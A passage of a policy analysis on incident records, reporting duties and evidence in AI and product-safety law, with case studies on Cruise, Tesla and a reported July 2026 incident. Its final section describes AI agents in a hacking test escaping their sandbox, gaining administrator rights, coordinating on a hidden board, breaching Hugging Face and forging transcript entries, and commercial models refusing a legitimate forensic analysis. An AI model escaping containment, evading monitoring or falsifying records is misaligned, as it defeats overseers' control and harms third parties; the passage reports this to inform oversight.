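In the baseline case, the supplier saves €140,000 by keeping no records. Audits change its choice once they detect more than a third of missing logs. Raising the penalty to €2.4 million also works, but an authority could not impose that much on a company of this size unless legislators changed the limit. A safe harbour gives the supplier legal protection from some penalties or uses of evidence in return for reporting, which reduces what it loses by being honest.

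The last row resembles the situation under the three state laws. The state cannot penalise a developer solely for keeping no usage logs, however often auditors discover this. Illinois's audits may still embarrass the developer, but they would deter it more if the law also required logs and set a penalty for not having them.

Fines deter least in the most serious cases. If the faulty triage software had injured patients in several hospitals, *L* might be €2 million. Even if the authority were certain to discover the missing logs, the maximum fine of €600,000 would not make it worthwhile to keep them. Other consequences can raise *M*, such as losing the right to sell the product or having a court in a lawsuit assume that the missing records were unfavourable.

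The model leaves out the benefits of keeping records. Logs help engineers repair faults and can clear a company that has done nothing wrong. If they were worth €150,000 to the supplier, keeping them would be the cheaper choice even at the starting point. The temptation to record less is therefore greatest for records that help an accuser more than an engineer, such as a memo in which a tester doubts that the product is safe. Few companies are likely to decide to keep no logs at all. Perhaps more often, a manager declines to pay for longer storage or a lawyer asks a colleague to telephone rather than write.

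### What Cruise told its regulators

A company can also keep good records but leave the worst part out of its report. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, did this after an accident in San Francisco.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at roughly seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

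The car's video showed the dragging, and Cruise staff knew about it when they met regulators the next day. Cruise later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate those meetings. The firm found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials and relied on it to show what had happened. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed it out. The company's first written report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, did not mention the dragging either.

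California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department then asked for the longer video and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video at their first meeting. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

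The sanctions came from four authorities:

- On 24 October 2023 the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, because it considered the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.
- In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and to accept closer supervision.
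- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid a trial if it met certain conditions.

The financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, little compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Within days it stopped all its driverless services in the United States, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition, so the accident was probably only part of the reason.

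Regulators could prove that the report was incomplete because the video existed. California's vehicle code requires automated cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the most important footage in this case came after the first impact. A company that kept only the legal minimum might have had much less footage to withhold. Cruise's cars needed cameras to drive, whereas the developer of a hiring system or an AI agent can often run its product without keeping a detailed record. For those products, heavier penalties for false reports could encourage companies to record less unless the law also penalised missing records.

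Cruise left the dragging out of a report that the law required. If an AI provider made a similar omission in its first report under Article 73 of the AI Act, it is unclear whether the authority could use the Act's fine for misleading replies.

### Protected reports in aviation

Wei and Heim describe the Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA rather than to the FAA, which regulates airlines. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

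Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude, but nobody is hurt. The pilot reports the mistake to NASA, whose analysts remove the pilot's name and other identifying details before adding the report to the database. NASA also sends the pilot a dated slip as proof of the report. If the FAA discovers the mistake from its own radar data, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot reported within ten days, made the mistake inadvertently and has not broken the rules in the previous five years.

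The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA may not use the NASA report against the pilot, but it may use the radar data, so the system protects the pilot's account without hiding the event.

This success is hard to repeat. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some of those 23 left because they thought it did little good. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data. Labour unions help to run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

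The aviation system also protects individuals, who often fear losing their jobs or licences. An AI developer is a company with lawyers, and it may mainly fear being sued by the people it harmed. Protecting an engineer who admits to switching off a monitor is easier to justify than protecting the company that left it off for three months.

### CIRCIA's limits on the use of reports

The US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, CIRCIA, protects companies more directly. Once its reporting duty takes effect, no one will be able to sue an organisation for submitting a required report. Courts cannot admit the report as evidence, and neither side in a lawsuit can demand it from the other. The same protection covers drafts and other documents created solely to prepare the report.

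Federal, state and local authorities may not take enforcement action using information they obtained solely through the report. This restriction does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets organisations report to CISA, the federal cyber security agency, instead of to the regulator itself.

Courts and regulators can still obtain ordinary logs, emails and engineering documents by the usual routes, because the organisation did not create them solely for the report. A hospital that reported an attack could not keep its network logs out of court by attaching copies to the report.

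CIRCIA also makes it risky not to report, because CISA can then subpoena the information and may pass what it receives to regulators or prosecutors. An organisation that reports on time therefore has better protection than one that waits for CISA to find out.

AI law could copy this design with one important change, because an organisation reporting under CIRCIA is usually the victim of an attack, whereas an AI developer may be reporting harm that its own product caused. The public therefore has less reason to excuse the developer, and an injured person needs its records more.

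### Safe harbours for AI developers

Several organisations want similar protection for AI developers. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. For voluntary frameworks, it also suggests a kind of bond, which each developer would pay before joining and get back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. A developer that stopped reporting could lose money without the state having to prove a breach.

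The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies share less when they fear penalties or lawsuits. The forum's members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information on serious risks. The forum wants to keep these exchanges separate from mandatory reporting, so that telling a competitor about a weakness does not trigger a legal duty. The argument is plausible, but the member companies would also benefit from narrower reporting duties.

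Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. However, the survey measured what physicians expected to do, and a company's board may respond differently.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 US reporting systems in areas such as medicine, transport and cyber security. They found that voluntary systems can miss many events even when they protect people who report. They therefore recommend mandatory reports for a narrow group of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Several of the protections they list, including those for doctors who report drug side effects, apply only to voluntary reports.

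The main objection to safe harbours is that they protect negligent companies. Suppose the triage supplier discovers in June that a blank field moves patients down the queue, and does nothing. In September the software delays treatment for a man with chest pain, and the supplier reports the incident the next day. If reporting gave it immunity, the supplier would escape the consequences of three months' neglect, and the man might receive no compensation.

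Supporters can reply that the law should protect the report but leave the underlying records usable, as CIRCIA does. The man's lawyer could not quote the supplier's report but could obtain the email from June and the logs from September, and the authority could use the same records to fine the supplier. This answers most of the objection, because reporting would not stop anyone from using the facts that prove the supplier's negligence.

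However, protecting only the report does little to change the incentive to record less, because *L* in the model comes from what honest records would reveal and so stays almost the same. To make keeping records the cheaper choice, the law would also have to reduce the fine for a company that reports promptly and hands over complete records. The AI Act already lets authorities take self-reporting into account, but companies could rely more easily on a published discount. The discount should not reduce the injured man's compensation, since he did not agree to it.

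A company should also lose the discount if it acted deliberately, left out facts it knew, or reported only after learning that someone else was about to. Cruise would not have qualified, because its first report left out the dragging. A pilot scheme such as the one GovAI recommends could test whether a discount leads to more candid reports or only lowers fines.

### Whether the enforcer should receive the reports

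A reporting system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that a single system rarely does both well. A company will tell a regulator less if it expects to be fined for what it reports. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need more than one system.

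An agency without the power to punish usually wins trust more easily. It may also be more willing to ask for reports of incidents, because a regulator can fear that a rise in incidents will make its own supervision look poor. But an agency without this power cannot hold anyone to account, and companies may ignore it. In the industries Wei and Heim studied, regulators usually received the mandatory reports.

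Reporting to an enforcer can also prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Companies probably improved their security to avoid having to report. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

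Current AI laws do not consistently separate receiving incident reports from imposing penalties. In the EU, the market surveillance authority receives the report and can also punish the provider. Illinois requires developers to send incident reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. California developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot impose penalties but may pass the reports to other state agencies. Developers there have no promise that the attorney general will not use their reports, so the separation offers them little reassurance.

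In an earlier, longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) suggest combining a voluntary system for learning with a separate system in which citizens' reports can lead to audits. For AI, it would make sense to send near misses to an agency without enforcement powers and incidents that caused serious harm to the enforcer. If a model tried to leave its test environment and a safeguard stopped it, a frank account would help other developers more than a fine would help the public. If the same model had caused a death, the enforcer should know at once.

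The law would need to state what happens when an event turns out to be worse than it first appeared. A developer might report a near miss in good faith and learn a month later that someone had been hurt. The developer should then have to send a new report to the enforcer, which could obtain the original records but not the first report. Without such a rule, companies would have a reason to describe every incident as a near miss.

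### Whistleblowers

Penalties and safe harbours work better when a company cannot count on its employees to stay silent. An employee who knows that colleagues have deleted logs can report it, which raises the chance of discovery even without an audit. In the model, if the risk of such a report raised *q* from 10% to 35%, the expected penalty would rise to €210,000, just enough to make keeping records the cheaper choice.

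California requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns and prohibits retaliation against protected employees. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that whistleblowers can sue a developer that violates their rights and can recover their legal costs. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois also requires an anonymous channel, along with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. But Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois law rules out private lawsuits, so an employee who suffered retaliation would have to rely on the attorney general or another employment law.

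The protection in California and Illinois covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but a database engineer told to keep logs for less time might not. California's legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protection, although contractors often test models and review their outputs. General whistleblower law may protect some of these people if they report a breach of the law, but protection is less certain if they report something dangerous that is legal.

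The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. An employer that dismisses someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had another reason. The protection depends on a breach or a reasonable suspicion of one, so it will be of limited use for high-risk systems until the duties covering them begin in December 2027. From then on, a supplier's engineer could safely tell the authority that the company was deleting its triage logs after a month.

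People outside the company can also complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 85 of the AI Act allows this for anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, so the nurse or the patient would not have to wait for the hospital. But they may know that the software ranked someone badly without knowing that its supplier had been aware of the fault since June. An employee can tell the authority about an email that mentions the fault, but if the company has deleted it, the authority may have only the employee's word.

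## Lost or withheld records in court

An injured person can sue a company that no regulator has investigated, but winning usually depends on the company's own records. The man in the triage example knows he had chest pain and waited four hours, but to win compensation from the software's supplier, he has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect damaged his heart. Most of the evidence is on the supplier's computers. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* notes that this imbalance in access to evidence has long obstructed claims, especially over sophisticated technology.

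A court can order a company to hand over evidence. If the evidence is missing, the court can sometimes presume part of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

### Disclosure under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new rules on compensation for defective products, which now expressly include software. It covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under a 1985 directive. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

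Under Article 9, a claimant who has started a lawsuit can ask for relevant evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal". The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The man could probably do this without the log, using his hospital chart and a doctor's opinion that patients with minor injuries should not have gone ahead of him.

The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It might order the supplier to produce that evening's log, the history of updates and any tests of blank fields, but not all its source code. It can also require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant faced with thousands of lines of codes. The supplier can ask for evidence too, such as the man's earlier heart records.

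Judges must consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties when they decide what disclosure to order. The court can take measures to keep a trade secret confidential during and after the case, such as restricting who may read it, so a trade secret is not an automatic reason to refuse disclosure.

Article 9 applies only to the other party to the lawsuit. The hospital did not make the software, so it would not normally be a defendant under the directive, and the man would have to use national procedural law to obtain the hospital's part of the log. He can ask the hospital for his own personal data under the GDPR.

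### When a court must presume a defect

If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

The presumption based on safety rules gives private claimants a way to enforce recording duties. According to the directive's preamble, it applies to a product that lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a court could therefore presume that a high-risk triage system with no automatic logging was defective. The position is less clear if the system logs everything and the supplier deletes the logs after two months. The supplier would have broken Article 19 of the Act, but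 a court might treat that as the supplier's misconduct rather than a defect in the product.

Even if the court presumes a defect, the man must still show that it caused his injury. The court must presume that causal link if the damage is typical of the defect, as heart damage after delayed treatment probably would be. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that each one it presumes is likely.

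The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. The supplier might run the man's data through a preserved copy of the old software and show that it ranked him second, or prove that staff had ignored the ranking. It could not avoid liability by proving that its own update introduced the fault after the sale. The field the nurse left blank would not reduce what the supplier owed the man, though national law might let the supplier recover some of the money from the hospital.

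The man has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. His right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The AI Act's ten-year rule for technical documents fits these periods fairly well, but its six-month minimum for logs is too short. He could sue in time and find that the technical documents still exist but the logs have been deleted.

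### Harms outside the directive and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for the loss of data they did not use professionally. The directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

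If a hiring system rejects a woman because of a career break, she has suffered none of the listed harms unless the rejection also made her ill. She would have to rely on discrimination law, and her rights to evidence would depend on her country.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have helped her. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those for discrimination, against both deployers and providers. If the company had refused to give her evidence about a high-risk system, she could have asked a court to order its disclosure before she sued. The court could also have ordered the company to preserve the evidence. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, though the company could have tried to disprove this.

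The Product Liability Directive contains no comparable power to order preservation. But it is more generous than the withdrawn proposal in one respect, because an injured person does not have to prove fault.

### National laws are running late

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and some will probably miss the deadline. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted draft laws in only about a third of member states. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found many countries making no progress.

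If a country has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the man generally could not rely on the directive itself against a private supplier. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but that may not be enough to create a new presumption.

Even countries that transpose the EU Product Liability Directive on time may handle evidence differently. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects some divergence in procedural requirements and notes that clarifying court decisions will take time. A judge in one country may order the supplier to disclose its test results, while a judge in another may consider the same request excessive.

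### US discovery and Rule 37(e)

In the United States, each side can demand relevant documents, data and testimony from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A party can also subpoena records from outsiders, such as a hospital. Discovery is usually broader than disclosure in Europe. If a company disobeys a discovery order, a federal court can treat disputed facts as proved or enter a default judgment, which decides the case against the company without a trial.

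Discovery cannot produce data that the company has already deleted, so the duty to preserve starts before discovery, when litigation is reasonably foreseeable. That may be months before anybody sues. A letter from the man's lawyer would be clear notice. The supplier's own serious-incident report could also make it hard to argue that a lawsuit was unforeseeable. Courts can also order preservation directly, as one did with OpenAI's chats.

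EDRM's *Rule 37* gives the text of the federal rule on lost electronic information, Rule 37(e), with notes by the committee that drafted it. A court can use the rule only if:

- the party should have preserved the information because it expected or was already involved in litigation;
- the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps;
- nobody can restore or replace it.

If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. It might exclude some of the company's evidence, or let both sides tell the jury about the missing log. These measures do not require proof of intent.

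A court may impose the harshest sanctions only if the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. These sanctions are presuming that the information was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, dismissing the case, and entering a default judgment. Gross negligence is not enough, because the committee reasoned that information lost through carelessness could have helped either side.

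A company that breaks a separate retention law has not necessarily breached its duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, because that law may have an unrelated purpose. A hospital supplier that deleted its logs a month too early could owe a regulator a fine and still face no sanction under Rule 37(e), if it had no reason at the time to expect a claim. State courts have their own rules, and some are stricter. In New York state courts, a judge may allow an adverse inference after a negligent loss.

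### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A fatal crash in Florida shows how hard it can be to obtain data that still exist. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and looked away to find it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

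Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", data that included what its cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued, and in May 2023 they began asking for the crash data. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its servers using two identification codes, did not find the snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent it. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash.

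Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A hacker working for the plaintiffs objected because starting the computer could trigger updates and destroy the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the snapshot and proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that it had possessed the data since the start of the lawsuit.

The plaintiffs asked for a default judgment or, failing that, a ruling that Autopilot was defective. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused both. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but did not find that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy them. The plaintiffs also had everything they needed three months before the trial. Under Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying court orders, she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs related to the snapshot. Rule 37(e)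 did not apply because it covers only lost information, and the plaintiffs had recovered theirs.

Thadani and Siddiqui also cite testimony from an Autopilot engineer that someone at Tesla had probably taken action to delete the copy in its central database. The testimony suggests more than a failure to find the copy, but it does not show why anyone would have deleted it.

The jury watched a video made from the snapshot. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved an attentive driver could have reacted in time. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending.

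In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Officially, the punitive damages were not for hiding data. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) noted that the court had considered the company's handling of data after the crash too remote from the injuries to count towards punitive damages. Tesla also complained that the jury should not have heard about the dispute. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a significant impact on the verdict, though nobody outside the jury room can know whether it did.

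Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Jenkins reported in *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict would deter companies from developing safer products. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. The court could therefore change the award without ruling on withheld data.

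Electrek links Benavides, a federal case, to a finding that Tesla's violations were "willful", but that finding appears to come from a different lawsuit. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 over documents about vehicle testing.

The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept a second copy of the data for five years and an expert knew how to read it. They also turned down a confidential settlement that would probably have kept the story from the public. The hacker said that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today. If triage software runs entirely on its supplier's servers, a second copy may never exist.

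### Three outcomes for the triage log

Suppose the supplier first sells its triage system in late 2028, when the directive and the AI Act's logging rules both apply. The system ranks the man too low on 1 March 2029, and the supplier deletes logs after six months.

If he sues in June, the log will still exist. It may show that his rank fell because of the blank field, or that he ranked near the top and staff overlooked him, which would mean the software was not at fault. Either way, the court can decide the case based on what happened.

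Suppose instead that he first complains in November and the supplier had no earlier warning. The log expired on 1 September and is no longer at the supplier's disposal, so on the better reading of Article 9, the supplier has not failed to disclose it. The man can still ask for the technical documents and have an expert test the old version, if the supplier kept it. If those tests show that a defect is likely, the court may presume one because it is difficult to prove. A US federal court could not use Rule 37(e), because the log was lost before the duty to preserve it began.

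In the worst case, the claimant's lawyer writes to the supplier on 1 August, and the supplier still lets the log be deleted a month later. In the United States, the supplier has probably breached its duty to preserve the log, but the sanction depends on whether it forgot to stop the deletion or meant to destroy the log. The EU directive does not expressly deal with destroyed evidence. A supplier could argue that it cannot disclose what it no longer has, which would reward it for deleting the log. A court might reject that argument or turn to national law. Germany's code of civil procedure, for example, lets a judge accept the other side's account of a document that a party destroyed to prevent its use.

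| What happened to the log | EU directive | US federal court |
|---|---|---|
| It exists, but the supplier withholds it | Court presumes a defect | Costs, or harsher sanctions for disobeying an order |
| It expired before anyone expected a claim | No presumption from the loss alone | No sanction under Rule 37(e) |
| The supplier carelessly deleted it after notice | Unclear, may depend on national law | Measures to cure the harm to the man's case |
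| The supplier deliberately deleted it after notice | Unclear, but a presumption is more likely | Adverse inference or default judgment possible |

### Whether an expired log should count against the supplier

The man did not choose the six-month retention period, but the missing log puts him at a disadvantage. Counting the loss against the supplier would give it a reason to keep logs longer, even when administrative fines are too low to do so.

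A missing log is evidence of a fault only if companies are more likely to delete damaging logs than harmless ones. Suppose 100 patients bring claims and the software was at fault in 30 of the cases. If every log expires after six months, 30% of the missing logs were damaging, the same share as in all the cases, so a log's absence is not evidence of a fault. If the supplier instead deletes 24 of the 30 damaging logs and seven of the 70 harmless ones, then 24 of the 31 missing logs, or 77%, were damaging. An adverse inference therefore makes sense when a supplier deletes logs selectively, but not when they expire routinely.

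If courts generally presumed against suppliers whose logs had expired, they would also penalise suppliers for following privacy law and encourage companies to keep every patient's data for the ten years in which someone might sue. The directive's help for claimants who face excessive difficulties is better, because it eases the man's burden without treating lawful deletion as a sign of guilt.

That protection should have limits, since a supplier that knows its faults take a long time to surface can choose a short retention period. An expired log should count against the supplier if the period was plainly too short for the system's purpose, as the AI Act's test would suggest. Warnings from other customers should also count as notice. If three hospitals had complained about blank fields in April, the supplier should have suspended deletion for all of them, even though it had never heard of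 this patient.

The supplier should have to prove that the deletion was routine, because only the supplier knows how its system works. A short record of each deletion, with the date, the rule applied and any complaints open at the time, would usually be enough and need not contain patient data.

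## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Nobody was hurt. Both companies kept detailed records and published accounts of the breach, although the law required little of this.

### Warnings, escape and disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran two models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access, and switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products have. OpenAI also offered one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that the company did not intend to release.

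OpenAI's 26 August technical report describes several weeks of warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service that supplied software packages, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took the service offline, saved its storage and built a replacement, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

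The breach followed within a week:

- 8 July: agents found a way through the rebuilt service and reached the internet.
- 11 to 13 July: agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, using login details they had found online and flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 of its server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it.
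- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: a new alert about OpenAI's own systems started an investigation.
- 20 July: OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

The companies compared records and established that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. When they warned Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials and, in its own investigation, found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Until then, Hugging Face knew what the attackers had done but not who they were, and OpenAI did not know that its agents' misbehavior included this attack.

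OpenAI took 12 days from the escape to identify its agents as the likely attackers, and announced this a day later. A shorter reporting deadline would therefore have made almost no difference. A duty to report near misses might have helped, because OpenAI discovered that the agents had administrator rights six days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. An outside official who received such a report could have asked why the tests were resuming so soon.

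OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate when it already understood the attack.

### What the reported figures count

News reports commonly give three figures for the breach: 1,200 agents, 700 participants and 17,000 actions. These figures come from different records and measure different things.

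METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the source for the numbers of agents. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

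Both numbers are estimates. OpenAI found most of the transcripts, 1,196 of them, by searching for the board's address, which would miss any agent that communicated only in other ways. To check for gaps, the investigators traced 100 random messages back to their authors, and they concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI's own account describes the same board and also attributes most of the attack to the research model.

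The number of actions comes from Hugging Face, the victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to more than 17,000 recorded events, and its animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The replay begins on 9 July in a third party's sandbox, two days before OpenAI dates the break-in to Hugging Face's production systems, so some of the actions took place outside Hugging Face.

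KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the agents carried out these actions "in a matter of hours". Hugging Face had written that the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend. The hours mentioned in its announcement were the time Hugging Face took to do its own analysis.

Hugging Face could not see most of what the agents did, including the more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged inside OpenAI. Dividing 17,613 actions by 700 agents therefore does not show that each took about 25.

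### Who held the records

Hugging Face had the log of the attackers' actions, including the commands they ran and the credentials they took. It used AI to analyse the log, but the commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. On 27 July it published a technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which left out live credentials and internal server names.

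OpenAI had the records that could explain why the agents acted as they did, including transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning, the contents of the message board, the earlier alerts and the models themselves. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. It later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and stopped all use of the model, which preserved important evidence while removing the danger.

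Other evidence was on the public internet, and neither company had collected all of it. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by outside researchers on 25 September, reconstructed more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from public web links the agents had created. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings. It had known that the agents used such links but had not known about this list of them, which had been public for more than two months.

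The group began looking only after three of its members learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their start-up's product in June. A duty on only the developer and the victim to preserve evidence would have missed these links. An investigator would also need to find out quickly which other companies' services the agents had used, and ask those companies to stop deleting data.

### What outside investigators could see

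METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They read about 1,300 transcripts, questioned nine researchers in some depth, and could ask for more data. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators had unusually good access for outsiders. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected using signs of the intrusion. OpenAI provided the larger set after they pointed out in a draft that this selection was incomplete. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, its conclusions would have been based on less than a quarter of the transcripts.

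The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so they could check their method. Resets had wiped the records of some activity. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had forged entries by making one command look like another. All the forgeries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but a skilful forgery would be harder to detect.

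The copy of the message board was less reliable as evidence. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained enough control of the system to make editing the board relatively feasible. METR considered serious tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. Regularly sending hashes of the board to an outside party would have made it possible to tell whether the board had been altered, at least for messages posted before the agents gained that control.

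The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They checked what they could and caught several mistakes, but acknowledged that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them. A public investigator would face the same volume of data and should at least be able to choose a model from a different developer.

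OpenAI and METR agreed in advance that the investigation would cover only the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine the events of May, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had responded. OpenAI could redact non-public information. According to METR, OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report.

The only detailed account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. No outsider has publicly confirmed who knew what. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records with little success, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

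### Whether California law required a report

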